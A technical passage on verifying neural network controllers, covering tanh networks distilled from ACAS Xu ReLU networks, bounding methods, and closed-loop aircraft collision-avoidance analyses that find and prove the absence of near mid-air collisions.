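Correcting a controller for one tilt property sometimes made it violate the other, which did not happen with HorizontalCAS. The two properties require opposite commands in neighbouring parts of the input space, and a correction in one part can affect the other. Verifying both properties in every round catches these violations.

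The proofs cover only the tilt commands, so Yang and colleagues measured overall performance by the average reward over 1,000 simulated flights. The average rose in 11 of the 15 attempts, by up to 8.8 percent, and fell in the other four, by up to 16.5 percent. They accepted a loss of up to 20 percent, so a repaired controller could pass even if it landed somewhat worse than the original.

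## Tanh networks distilled from ReLU controllers

Yang and colleagues' repairs changed the rocket controllers' weights but kept their ReLUs. Distillation, which trains a new network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher), can also change the activation function. A tanh student of an ACAS Xu network has the same inputs, five scores and properties to satisfy as its teacher, so it can be used to test how well a verifier handles curved activation functions on a familiar task.

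Li and colleagues tested their probabilistic hulls on nine tanh networks distilled from ReLU controllers. Their rocket controllers were all ReLU networks, as are the ACAS Xu networks in the 2026 competition described by Ladner and colleagues, so distilled tanh networks are still used only occasionally, in research tests. The tool ReluSplitter makes benchmarks harder in a different way, by rewriting a ReLU network so that it computes the same function but takes longer to verify.

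### Training a student

Ordinary training compares a network's output with a "hard" target, such as the correct label of an image. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) explains that distillation can add "soft" targets, the values in the teacher's output layer. For an ACAS Xu network, the hard target would be the chosen advisory and the soft target would be all five scores, which the system needs for its weighted averages.

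The ReLU teacher can score any input, so the training data isn't limited to the grid points of the original table. The tanh student then reproduces the teacher's errors between grid points and adds some of its own.

The April 2026 preprint by Li and colleagues cites a general survey of distillation but does not give the student networks' size, their training data or how often their advisories match the teachers'. Li and colleagues released their code and experimental data, which may let others measure how closely the students match the teachers.

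### Why splitting never makes a tanh exact

Fixing the state of every ReLU leaves a linear formula, but tanh is not exactly linear on any interval.

If a verifier replaces a curve with the chord joining its endpoints over a range of width w, the error is at most Mw²/8, where M is the largest absolute value of the curve's second derivative. For tanh, M = 4/(3√3), or about 0.77. The table compares this bound with the error for a ReLU, whose upper line is furthest from the true value at the kink.

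| Width of the range | Tanh: error at most | ReLU with its kink in the middle | ReLU with no kink in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 × 1 / 8 = 0.096 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.77 × 1/4 / 8 = 0.024 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.77 × 1/16 / 8 = 0.006 | 0.0625 | 0 |

Over these short ranges, a straight line fits a tanh more closely than a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. Halving the input range divides the tanh's approximation error by four, but divides the ReLU's by only two if the kink stays in the middle. However, splitting the range once at the kink removes the ReLU's error completely, while a tanh keeps some error after any number of splits. Many ReLUs also have no error to begin with because their inputs never change sign.

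Splitting can still prove a property that holds with a positive margin. If the smallest margin is 0.01, the verifier finishes once its boxes are small enough to keep the total error below 0.01. If the output touches the limit without crossing it, the margin is zero and the splitting may never end. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) notes that a mixed-integer linear program, which combines linear constraints with yes-or-no choices, can express the whole problem for a piecewise linear network. Smooth networks have no such general formulation.

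In theory the obstacle may go deeper. *SART* (2026), which encodes ReLU networks using absolute values, excludes smooth tanh from its exact method and cites Richardson's theorem, under which no program can settle every question about a certain class of expressions. That theorem depends on the sine function, however, and tanh needs only exponentials:

tanh z = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1).

The logician Alfred Tarski asked whether a program could decide every statement about real numbers and exponentials. The problem is still open, so tanh verification is not known to be undecidable.

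The theoretical results are much less discouraging for "robust" verification, in which, roughly, the verifier may ignore violations that a tiny change would remove. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that robust verification is NP-complete for tanh, as ordinary verification is for ReLU. For several other smooth functions, including arctan and the Gaussian curve, exact verification is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

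In practice, some of the ReLU methods stop working. Reluplex and exact star sets both rely on each neuron having two straight pieces. ProbStar has the same restriction, so Li and colleagues could compare their hulls only with simple branch and bound on the tanh students. Other verifiers still run but lose their guarantee of an answer. Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, show that their verifier VeriNet is complete for ReLU networks but only sound for sigmoid and tanh. (The sigmoid is another S-shaped curve, running from 0 to 1.)

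### Chords, tangents and the choice between them

A verifier that uses linear bounds needs one line above the tanh and one below it. For positive inputs the curve bends downwards, so the chord lies below it and every tangent lies above it. For negative inputs the chord lies above the curve and every tangent lies below it.

A range that includes zero takes more care. Between −1 and 1, the chord crosses the curve at zero, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. A valid upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it again at about z = 0.46. By symmetry, the lower line has the same slope:

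0.816z − 0.055 ≤ tanh z ≤ 0.816z + 0.055.

Where the verifier can use any tangent, the best choice depends on the rest of the network. Take y = tanh(x) − x/2 for x between 0 and 1. The true maximum is 0.266. Replacing the tanh by a tangent gives these upper limits on y:

| Tangent touches at | Upper limit on y |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.355 |
| 0.88 | 0.266 |
| 1 | 0.342 |

The tangent at 0.88 has slope 1/2, which cancels the −x/2 term, so the bound equals the exact maximum. A tangent at 0.5 gives a looser bound, even though it fits the curve closely across the whole range. The verifier can therefore search for a good tangent point, as α,β-CROWN does for the slope α.

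*Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) compared its linear approximation with three earlier ones by measuring the largest input change for which a verifier could still prove that the network's answer stays the same. On four tanh networks with one hidden layer, the new approximation raised that limit by 16 to 54 percent.

Tighter bounds do not always lead to more solved instances. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) tuned the search for tangent points automatically and improved the average bound for a tanh image classifier at every size of input change tested. At a change of 0.0039, about one brightness level in 255, this solved one more instance. The bounds were generally much weaker than for a sigmoid classifier with the same properties. This may be because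 tanh is a stretched sigmoid with eight times the maximum curvature, although training can offset this with smaller weights.

A verifier can choose a line's slope and then shift the line until it just touches the curve, instead of choosing the point of contact. For a slope s between 0 and 1, the line can touch a tanh only where 1 − tanh² z = s or at an end of the input range, so the verifier has few points to check. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) optimises shifted lines for many activation functions, including some without a simple formula for these points. Its tests included a tanh network with six layers of 500 neurons, far larger than an ACAS Xu network. Optimising the lines significantly increased the share of properties proved on image classifiers, and the gain was larger for handwritten digits than for colour photographs.

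### Where to cut

The simplest way to split a tanh network is to cut its input box, as for ACAS Xu. A verifier can also cut the range of a single neuron's input. Zero is the only sensible place to cut for a ReLU, but it can be a poor choice for a tanh.

Suppose a neuron's input ranges from −1 to 3. The table gives the vertical gap between the closest pair of parallel lines that enclose the curve on each piece.

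| Cut at | Gap on the left piece | Gap on the right piece |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | 0.65 | – |
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 1 (the midpoint) | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Cutting at zero separates the part of tanh that bends upwards from the part that bends downwards, but it leaves most of the error in the piece to the right of zero, which contains both a steep section and a nearly flat one. Cutting this range at its midpoint works much better. On a range from −1 to 1, the midpoint is zero, and cutting there reduces the gap only from 0.11 to 0.08.

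GenBaB, which Shi, Jin and colleagues published in 2025, extends branch and bound to smooth activations and other nonlinear operations. It computes good cutting points in advance and looks them up during verification. To decide which neuron to cut, it uses its existing linear bounds to estimate how much each possible cut would improve the final bound. Entesari and Fazlyab class GenBaB with methods that enclose each neuron separately. Their own work tries to avoid the slack that accumulates when a verifier combines hundreds of these enclosures.

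### Bounding the whole network's curvature

Because a tanh network is smooth from input to output, a verifier can approximate the entire network around one point. Let f be the output, c the centre of a region and ε the distance from the centre to its edge. Entesari and Fazlyab combine three upper limits on f:

- f(c) + L₀ε
- f(c) + ‖∇f(c)‖ε + ½L₁ε²
- f(c) + ‖∇f(c)‖ε + ½λε² + (1/6)L₂ε³

Here L₀ bounds how fast the output can change, L₁ how fast its gradient can change, and L₂ how fast its curvature can change. λ is the greatest upward curvature at the centre, or zero if the function bends downwards in every direction there. The first limit uses the worst possible slope throughout, the second uses the actual slope at the centre, and the third also uses the actual curvature there.

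A single tanh around c = 1, with L₀ = 1, L₁ = 0.77 and L₂ = 2, shows how the limits behave. (Since a tanh only rises, its maximum is simply its value at the right-hand end. A whole network has no such shortcut.)

| ε | True maximum | First limit | Second limit | Third limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.905 | 1.262 | 1.068 | 1.013 |
| 0.25 | 0.848 | 1.012 | 0.891 | 0.872 |
| 0.125 | 0.809 | 0.887 | 0.820 | 0.815 |

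Around c = 0, the first limit is the lowest because the slope is already at its greatest there. The verifier uses the lowest of the three limits for each box and halves any box where that limit is too loose. Entesari and Fazlyab's main contribution is a way to compute L₂ for a deep network layer by layer from its weights.

The method's test case was a controller for a simulated quadrotor. The controller has six inputs, two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons and three outputs, and it imitates a model predictive controller that flies to a target while avoiding two spherical obstacles. The task was to compute a set containing every state the quadrotor could reach over ten steps, or one second of flight. The comparison method uses only the slope and the limit on its rate of change.

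| Tolerance | Method | Boxes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Slope only | 908,000 | 320 |
| 0.01 | Slope and curvature | 120,000 | 109 |
| 0.001 | Slope only | 1,613,000 | 555 |
| 0.001 | Slope and curvature | 435,000 | 531 |

Using the curvature greatly reduced the number of boxes, but each box took about three times as long to process. At the finer tolerance, the difference in total time was smaller than the variation between runs. Both tolerances are far from an exact answer, and even this small network needed more than 100,000 boxes for one second of flight. The program ran on a CPU, so a GPU version might be considerably faster.

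### Replacing the curve by straight pieces

Another option is to give up the curve. Hard tanh rises in a straight line from −1 to 1 and is flat on either side. *SART* writes it exactly as

½(|z + 1| − |z − 1|),

which its ReLU method can handle. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* likewise extends exact star sets to the hard sigmoid, a straight-sided version of the sigmoid.

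Using hard tanh in place of tanh works well if the designers train the controller with it from the start. Swapping it into a finished tanh network is riskier, because the two functions differ by up to 0.24, at z = ±1. A proof about the altered network would not apply to the original.

A verifier can close this gap by using more pieces and tracking the error. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) shows that the network's error is at most a weighted sum of its neurons' errors. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of 50 tanh neurons, each with an output weight of 0.1. Chords of width 1/4 approximate each neuron to within 0.006, so the output is off by at most 50 × 0.1 × 0.006 = 0.03. If an exact verifier proves that the simplified network meets a property with a margin above 0.03, the original meets it too.

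The drawback is that there are more combinations of pieces to check. Covering inputs from −2 to 2 takes 16 chords of width 1/4, so N neurons allow up to 16ᴺ combinations, compared with 2ᴺ for ReLUs. Bounds on the inputs rule out most of them, as with ReLUs, but a more accurate approximation always leaves more to check.

### Are the tanh students harder?

The tests by Li and colleagues allow a rough comparison between teachers and students on property 2. The table shows how much probability each method left undecided. "Halving" is simple branch and bound that always cuts the longest side of a box. It had a time limit of 1,800 seconds on the students.

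| Network | Teacher, hulls: undecided | Seconds | Student, hulls: undecided | Seconds | Student, halving: undecided | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁,₆ | 0.0153 | 47 | 0.0180 | 264 | 0.0603 | Limit |
| N₂,₂ | 0.0675 | 241 | 0.0178 | 142 | 0.0384 | Limit |
| N₂,₉ | 0.0459 | 249 | 0.0492 | 687 | 0.1104 | Limit |
| N₃,₁ | 0.0487 | 190 | 0.0135 | 68 | 0.0155 | 1,413 |
| N₃,₆ | 0.0673 | 360 | 0.0682 | 1,189 | 0.2262 | Limit |
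| N₃,₇ | 0.0763 | 386 | 0.0775 | 1,339 | 0.2318 | Limit |
| N₄,₁ | 0.0383 | 155 | 0.0136 | 60 | 0.0163 | 1,020 |
| N₄,₇ | 0.0659 | 382 | 0.0222 | 397 | 0.1007 | Limit |
| N₅,₃ | 0.0266 | 81 | 0.0177 | 303 | 0.1114 | Limit |

Overall, the hull method took about twice as long on the students as on the teachers. But it was faster on three of the nine students than on their teachers, and it left less probability undecided on five. Halving finished on two students within half an hour, but did not finish on any of the nine teachers within two hours. So a tanh student can be considerably easier to verify than the ReLU network it was distilled from.

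One likely reason is that distillation changes the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, where the verifier does most of its splitting. The student of N₃,₁ violates the property much less often than its teacher, so the verifier has less of a boundary to resolve. The student of N₃,₇ violates it with a probability of at least 5.5 percent and took the longest of all to verify. The students may also have fewer neurons than the teachers, which would make them easier to verify regardless of the activation function.

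A cleaner test would change only the activation and keep the task and layers fixed. *Verified SHAP* (2026) ran a similar comparison on mushroom classifiers with ReLU, tanh and Swish, which is smooth like tanh. Its program computes how much each input feature contributes to the output. The program took longer on the two smooth networks but reached exact values for all three. This result doesn't directly apply to safety properties, because the contributions are sums over finitely many feature combinations, while a safety property covers a continuous range of inputs.

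Some designers choose tanh despite the extra work. A control barrier function marks out a set of states that a controller can keep a vehicle inside. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) found that tanh networks consistently gave the largest such sets. On identical trained networks, its linear-bound method was much faster than earlier verifiers based on general logic solvers, and it also worked on much larger networks. The paper did not directly compare its method with ReLU methods because the activation is different.

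### Old answers do not carry over

The same results show that a student can behave differently from its teacher on the property being tested. For N₃,₁, the hull method gave an upper bound of 0.972 on the teacher's probability of satisfying property 2 and a lower bound of 0.986 on the student's. If both tests used the same input distribution, distillation at least halved the probability of a violation.

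A student can also break a property that its teacher satisfies, which is more worrying. This can happen even if the two rarely disagree, because a small error can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores. N₅,₃ is the only one of the nine teachers known to satisfy property 2 everywhere. The range for its student is 0.9823 to 1.0000, so the student may or may not satisfy the property everywhere.

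The teacher's proof can carry over to the student if the difference between their scores has a guaranteed limit. If every student score is within ε of the teacher's score throughout the property's input set, the gap between any two scores changes by at most 2ε. The student then satisfies every comparison that the teacher satisfies by more than 2ε. A low average error on test points does not guarantee that the scores stay within ε across the whole input set.

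A verifier could prove the limit by analysing both networks side by side, as Habeeb and colleagues did with pairs of rocket controllers. It would have to handle ReLU and tanh together, and the proof might be no easier than verifying the student directly. For a benchmark, it is simpler to treat the student as a new network and work out all its answers again.

### Distilling a network to make it easier to verify

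*Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* uses distillation to produce a network that the verifier can handle. The designer changes the architecture, then trains the new network to match the old one.

Distillation can also transfer robustness. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses image classifiers that withstand attacks in tests but are hard to prove robust to train students that are easier to prove robust. The method improved the balance between accuracy and provable robustness for both ReLU students and a tanh student. The branch-and-bound program used in the main tests did not support the tanh network, so the tanh results come from CROWN's linear bounds and may understate the network's robustness.

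Much of this work on controllers aims to reduce the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it. If a property holds with margin m at the centre of a box, and L is also a Lipschitz constant for the margin, then the margin at distance r from the centre is at least m − Lr. The verifier can therefore accept boxes that extend up to m/L from their centres. Halving L doubles this distance, so with n inputs, covering the same region takes up to 2ⁿ times fewer boxes. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and would need up to 32 times fewer, while a Rocket Lander controller has nine and would need up to 512 times fewer.

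The closed-loop tool ReachNN encloses a controller in polynomials, with an error that grows in proportion to the controller's Lipschitz constant, L. A later version can distil the controller into a student network with a smaller L while preserving its performance. In a case study of an autonomous vehicle that had to reach a target without entering unsafe areas, distillation significantly improved the reachability analysis.

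A smaller L helps only if the margin m shrinks proportionally less. Multiplying the final layer of an ACAS Xu network by one half halves both L and the gaps between the scores, so m/L and the advisories stay the same. The student has to vary more gently while keeping the scores well apart. This is difficult where the right advisory changes over a short distance, because a network that varies more gently has a wider band of inputs around each change where the two best scores are nearly equal.

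## ACAS Xu in closed loop with the aircraft

A network can satisfy the ten ACAS Xu properties without keeping aircraft apart, and this is true of both the ReLU teachers and their tanh students. Five of the 45 networks handle encounters between aircraft at the same altitude. Six of the properties apply to at least one of these five, and the networks satisfy all six except property 2, which turned out not to be a real requirement. Yet in some encounters these networks steer the ownship into a collision. In one such encounter, the aircraft would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if the system had done nothing.

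The ten properties cannot rule this out because each covers a single evaluation of one network. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues add in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* that the properties were not written with collision courses in mind. Their closed-loop tests start from encounters in which the aircraft would collide or nearly collide if neither turned.

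### One second of flight

In the version of the loop that Sheikhi and Bak describe, the system repeats four steps every second:

1. It converts the aircraft's positions and headings into the distance ρ and the angles θ and ψ.
2. It selects the network for the previous advisory and the time τ to loss of vertical separation.
3. It runs that network and picks the advisory with the lowest score.
4. The ownship follows the advisory until the next decision. It flies straight for "clear of conflict", turns at 1.5 degrees per second for a weak turn and at 3 degrees per second for a strong one.

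The usual model of the motion is a Dubins aircraft, which flies in a plane at constant speed v. With heading ω and turn rate u, its position (x, y) changes according to

ẋ = v cos ω, ẏ = v sin ω, ω̇ = u.

The turning circle has a radius of v/u, where v is the aircraft's speed and u is its turn rate in radians per second. At 1,145 feet per second, a weak turn has a radius of 43,736 feet, or more than seven nautical miles. At 114 feet per second, the radius is only about 4,400 feet. An aircraft at this lower speed can reverse its heading in a minute of strong turning, but it ends up less than a mile from where it began, while a fast intruder may have flown ten miles.

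The networks' bias towards the previous advisory reduces rapid switching, but two otherwise identical encounters can produce different advice if the previous advisories differed. If the aircraft are closing vertically, τ falls by one each second, which also changes the network in use from time to time. One 75-second flight, described below, used ten different networks.

A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. In the simplified loop, this means ρ is below 500 feet while τ is zero.

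### Ten encounters, followed forwards

The benchmark by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues has ten encounters at equal altitude:

| No. | Encounter | Intruder's direction from the ownship | Distance, feet | Ownship, feet per second | Intruder, feet per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left abeam | 90° left | 43,736 | 954.6 | 1,050 |
| 2 | Intruder tail chase | Behind | 43,736 | 462.6 | 900 |
| 3 | Right gaining | 135° right | 43,736 | 100 | 200 |
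| 4 | Left gaining | 135° left | 43,736 | 204.9 | 600 |
| 5 | Left closing | 45° left | 43,736 | 362.3 | 300 |
| 6 | Right abeam | 90° right | 43,736 | 609.3 | 750 |
| 7 | Right isosceles | 67.5° right | 87,472 | 1,145.9 | 1,145 |
| 8 | Right closing | 45° right | 43,736 | 636.2 | 450 |
| 9 | Ownship tail chase | Ahead | 43,736 | 497.4 | 60 |
| 10 | Head-on | Ahead | 120,000 | 600 | 600 |

The speeds and headings follow from the triangle formed by the two starting points and the point where the paths meet. In eight of the ten encounters, the aircraft would meet after 100 seconds of straight flight. The aircraft fly in opposite directions only in the last encounter, because air traffic rules normally keep such aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart in altitude.

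The benchmark turns each encounter into a set of starting states by letting the ownship's position vary by up to 5,000 feet either way across its path and up to 200 feet either way along it. Speeds and initial headings stay fixed, and the intruder flies straight. No flight from that set must lead to an NMAC. In this benchmark, the system makes a decision every two seconds instead of every second.

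Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used NNV and nnenum, the two star-set tools already used on the open-loop properties. Each tool computes the set of positions the aircraft can reach after two seconds and checks the distance between them. It then passes the set through the right network and finds every advisory that could have the lowest score. If more than one advisory is possible, the analysis branches, because aircraft from different starting points now turn in different directions.

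The number of branches can grow quickly. Suppose that every set allows two advisories. If the program records which advisories belong to which set, the number of sets doubles at each step and reaches 512 at the tenth. If it instead combines every set with every advisory, the number soon grows fivefold at each step and reaches 781,250 at the tenth. Keeping each set paired with its own advisories was one of the main improvements to NNV.

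The sets can also become too large. Suppose a verifier encloses the ownship's possible velocities in an upright square and, after each second of a strong turn (3° per second), encloses the rotated square in a new upright one. Each new square has sides cos 3° + sin 3°, or about 1.051, times as long as the last. After 50 seconds the sides are 12 times too long, although the true set has only rotated. A slightly oversized set can also cross the boundary between two advisories and start a branch that no real flight would follow.

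Star sets avoid this error because they represent rotations exactly, but they cannot exactly represent the square root and arctangent that convert positions into ρ and θ. NNV therefore treats ρ and θ as extra variables with their own equations of motion and encloses the solutions using CORA, a reachability tool for nonlinear systems. nnenum simulates points within each set and fits a local linear approximation. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that the computed sets look much like simulated flights, but they do not measure how much excess accumulates at each step. They give no bound on the error of nnenum's linear approximation, so its proofs depend partly on that error being small compared with the distance between the aircraft.

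Both tools verified all ten encounters. In the head-on case, the ownship flew about 30,000 feet and then turned right. By then the aircraft were 60,000 feet apart, just inside the range where the networks begin to give advice. In the chase from behind, the ownship turned right if it started to the right of the intruder's path and left if it started to the left. The smallest distances were well above 500 feet.

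On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter and NNV took 140,819 seconds, or about 39 hours. This makes nnenum about 800 times faster, although the paper's conclusion gives four orders of magnitude. nnenum splits a set only when the advisories require it, whereas NNV divides the starting set in advance. A computer could have run about half a million simulations in the time nnenum needed for one encounter, but they would not have covered the positions between those simulated.

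In 1,000 random simulations of each encounter, the final positions computed by the two tools usually differed by less than a foot. In the chase from behind, however, they differed by 243 feet sideways on average and by as much as 1,100 feet. The tools had produced different advisories at one step, probably because a tiny numerical difference reversed the order of two almost equal scores. The safety margin was large enough to cover this difference, but a smaller margin might not have been.

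An earlier attempt, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), combined ReluVal's symbolic intervals with validated simulation, which computes guaranteed limits on the aircraft's motion. According to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, that method could verify only 75 percent of the starting area when the intruder came from the side, while the star sets verified all of it.

Forward analysis does not always give a clear answer. In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues combined nnenum with Verse, which computes reachable sets for several interacting vehicles. They let the ownship start anywhere along a 2,000-foot line and added noise to its measurements of the intruder's position. In one encounter, with the ownship at 148 feet per second and the intruder at 579, no reachable set touched the intruder's path. In another,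 at 690 and 1,147 feet per second, about half of them crossed it. These crossings do not establish a collision, because the aircraft may pass the same point at different times. The first result is not strictly a proof either, because Verse's bounds on how far neighbouring flights can diverge were estimated from simulations and hold only with high probability.

### Working backwards from a collision

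The ten encounters cover a tiny part of what ACAS Xu might face. Extending forward analysis to every speed and direction would need an enormous number of starting sets, almost all of them harmless. Sheikhi and Bak point to changing the controller by quantising its inputs as an alternative that scales better. A 2022 search based on this idea works backwards from collisions to check whether any flight could have led to them.

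Quantising an input means rounding it to the nearest point on a grid. The coarsest grid in the search rounds positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. Because the network then receives only a finite number of different inputs, the program can run the network on each relevant input and record the advisory, without reasoning about ReLUs. The aircraft still move continuously, since only the network's inputs are rounded.

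The program first divides all possible collision states into small sets. With the coarsest grid there are 4 areas covering the 500-foot circle, 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 ranges of intruder speed, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 kinds of vertical motion:

4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200.

From each set, the program works backwards as follows:

1. It takes the advisory that the ownship has just followed and reverses one second of motion. For a fixed turn rate, this is a linear operation on positions and velocities, and star-like sets represent the result exactly.
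2. It considers each of the five advisories that could have come before. This determines which network was making the decision.
3. It lists the grid points that the earlier states could have been rounded to and runs the network on each one.
4. It keeps only the states for which the network chooses the advisory from step 1. If no states remain, no flight could have reached the collision this way, and the branch ends.
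5. If some remaining states put the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the networks' range, the program has found a complete flight from a legitimate start to a collision. Otherwise, it goes back another second.

In one real counterexample, the flight ends 254 feet from the intruder after a strong right turn. One second earlier, the distance was 1,299 feet and the previous advisory was weak right, so the active network was N₃,₁. For that state, N₃,₁ outputs strong right, as required, so the program keeps the branch. One second before that, at 2,359 feet, N₃,₁ must output weak right, and it does. The program can trace this chain back one minute, to a starting distance of 61,462 feet.

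If every branch ends, the quantised system is safe for all the starting states covered. Unlike a forward analysis, the calculation does not overestimate the sets, because the reversed motion and the network's choices are both exact for the quantised system. Overestimation therefore cannot make a safe system look unsafe.

A proof of safety holds only for the quantised system, because the original networks receive unrounded inputs. When the program finds an unsafe flight, it simulates the original system from a starting point in the middle of the unsafe set. If that flight also ends in a collision, the counterexample is confirmed for the original system. If not, the program halves one of the grid spacings and searches again.

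### The collisions

The search covered every speed and direction in the networks' range, under assumptions that favour the system: sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory immediately and turns at exactly the right rate, speeds stay constant, and the intruder flies straight. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the program usually found a collision in less than a minute, and simulations of the original networks confirmed the collision.

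Four of the confirmed cases are:

| Encounter | Ownship, feet per second | Intruder, feet per second | Duration, seconds | Final distance, feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder crosses from the left | 140 | 1,113 | About 60 | 309 |
| Intruder catches up from behind | 114 | 1,100 | About 60 | 254 |
| Fast ownship, with vertical motion | 964 | 1,198 | 75 | 499 |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | About 160 | 471 |

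When the intruder crosses from the left, the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but this is too late for the slow ownship to get clear. Extending the range might help, but it would probably require retraining the networks. Another suggestion was to add a "do not turn" advisory, since "clear of conflict" in practice allows an aircraft to make any manoeuvre.

The chase from behind is more troubling because the system causes the collision. Based on their starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight. The system starts a weak right turn at a distance of about 54,500 feet, and the ownship gradually turns back into the intruder's path. Engineers often judge a collision-avoidance system by comparing the number of collisions with and without it over many simulated encounters. A system can do well on that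 measure and still cause collisions like this one.

In the case with vertical motion, the ownship keeps turning right until the end, although stopping the turn a few seconds earlier would probably have prevented the NMAC. As the countdown runs and the advisories change, the system switches from N₁,₈ through eight other networks to N₅,₁. The final distance is only 1.5 feet inside the limit, so this violation is much less serious than the first two.

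The collision in the slow-intruder case probably results from the way the network represents angles. The ownship turns weakly left for almost a minute and a half. The intruder then passes directly behind it, and θ jumps from −179.3° to 179.4°. These directions are almost identical, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. The advisory changes at once from weak left to strong right, and the aircraft collide 16 seconds later. Nobody has confirmed that the jump is the cause by retraining the network with a representation that does not jump, such as the sine and cosine of the angle.

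The search did prove the quantised system safe for high ownship speeds, between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, and intruder speeds across the whole range. The program used a finer grid, with spacings of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, and checked 3.7 million collision sets in about 32 minutes. Lowering the ownship's speed to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second led to the third case in the table.

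The networks steered the flights in the counterexamples. These flights do not show whether the original lookup table would have made the same mistakes, so they cannot be used to determine how much of the error comes from the compression and how much from the early table.

### How rare the collisions are

Random testing can find some of these failures. About 1,700 of 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude ended in an NMAC. When the aircraft also had vertical motion, the rate was only seven in 150 million. The simulations missed the more surprising cases. The slowest intruder in the simulated collisions at equal altitude flew at 928 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390. The fastest ownship in any simulated collision flew at 452 feet per second, while the search found a collision with the ownship flying at 964.

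Sheikhi and Bak turned such tests into a series of eight benchmarks, T1 to T8, and ran a million simulations of each. T1 varies only the intruder's starting position. Later benchmarks add speeds and headings, and T8 varies all of them. Their table gives the collision rates in percent, but its caption describes them as collisions per million. The rates must be percentages, because one of them is 0.0008 and a count of collisions has to be a whole number. The rate for T8 at equal altitude is therefore about 8 in a million, close to the 11 in a million from the earlier simulations.

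If the intruder turns constantly in one direction, the rate for T8 rises sharply, to between 411 and 599 in a million depending on the turn. An intruder that is faster than the ownship and deliberately turns towards it can always force a collision, so no controller could pass a test that allowed this. Testing against an intruder that is slower or makes only limited turns is more useful.

In 2023, Sheikhi and Bak thought existing tools could not fully verify T8. But at equal altitude, random simulation found collisions in all eight benchmarks, so a sound verifier could not prove any of them safe as a whole. It could still find the boundary of the unsafe region or prove parts of the starting set safe. Sheikhi and Bak also proposed harder variants with position errors of 100 feet, inexact turns, delays of up to a quarter of a second and a 16-variable model of an F-16 fighter in place of the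 Dubins aircraft.

The rates depend heavily on how the simulations choose their encounters. Sampling all speeds equally gives a 70-knot drone overtaken by a 650-knot jet the same weight as any other pair, which doesn't reflect actual air traffic. But the slow-intruder case involves aircraft at about 66 and 231 knots, both ordinary speeds.

### Simpler systems and longer guarantees

Researchers have obtained broader proofs for simpler systems. Julian and Kochenderfer verified HorizontalCAS, an open system related to ACAS Xu, with speeds fixed at 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. Their method divides the encounters into 74 million small cells, uses symbolic intervals to find which advisories the networks can give in each cell, and determines which cells the aircraft can reach next. This took 227 hours of processor time, mostly to analyse the networks. Unlike the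 backward search, the method can account for sensor errors, inexact turns and delayed pilot reactions.

For the same two speeds, the backward search proved the quantised ACAS Xu system safe in 60.6 seconds, even though its networks have twice as many neurons per layer. If all 128 virtual processors were busy throughout, the search used about two hours of processor time. That is roughly a hundredfold saving, although the raw times differ by a factor of more than 10,000. The search also relied on stricter assumptions and a rounded controller.

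VerticalCAS is simpler still because it tells the ownship to climb or descend instead of turning, and vertical motion can be described with fewer variables than motion in a plane, and no angles. It is a research system loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues cite two closed-loop verifications of VerticalCAS. Julian and Kochenderfer used reachable sets, while Akintunde and colleagues encoded the network and the motion together as a mixed-integer linear program.

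Computing reachable sets step by step gives guarantees only for the steps computed. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) obtains guarantees over unlimited time by first proving a rule about the motion and then checking the network against it.

A simplified example shows the idea. An ownship climbs at v feet per second towards an intruder in level flight and must stay at least 100 feet below it. Suppose the ownship can reduce its climb rate by 8 feet per second every second. It then needs v²/16 feet of height to level off, so it can still avoid the intruder if the gap g between them satisfies

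g ≥ 100 + v²/16.

At 40 feet per second, this requires a gap of 200 feet. If the controller decides once a second, it may continue the climb only when the gap is at least 240 feet, because the ownship will climb another 40 feet before the next decision. Otherwise, it has to start levelling off. If the controller always follows this rule, the inequality holds at the next decision and, by the same argument, at every later one, so the proof covers any number of steps.

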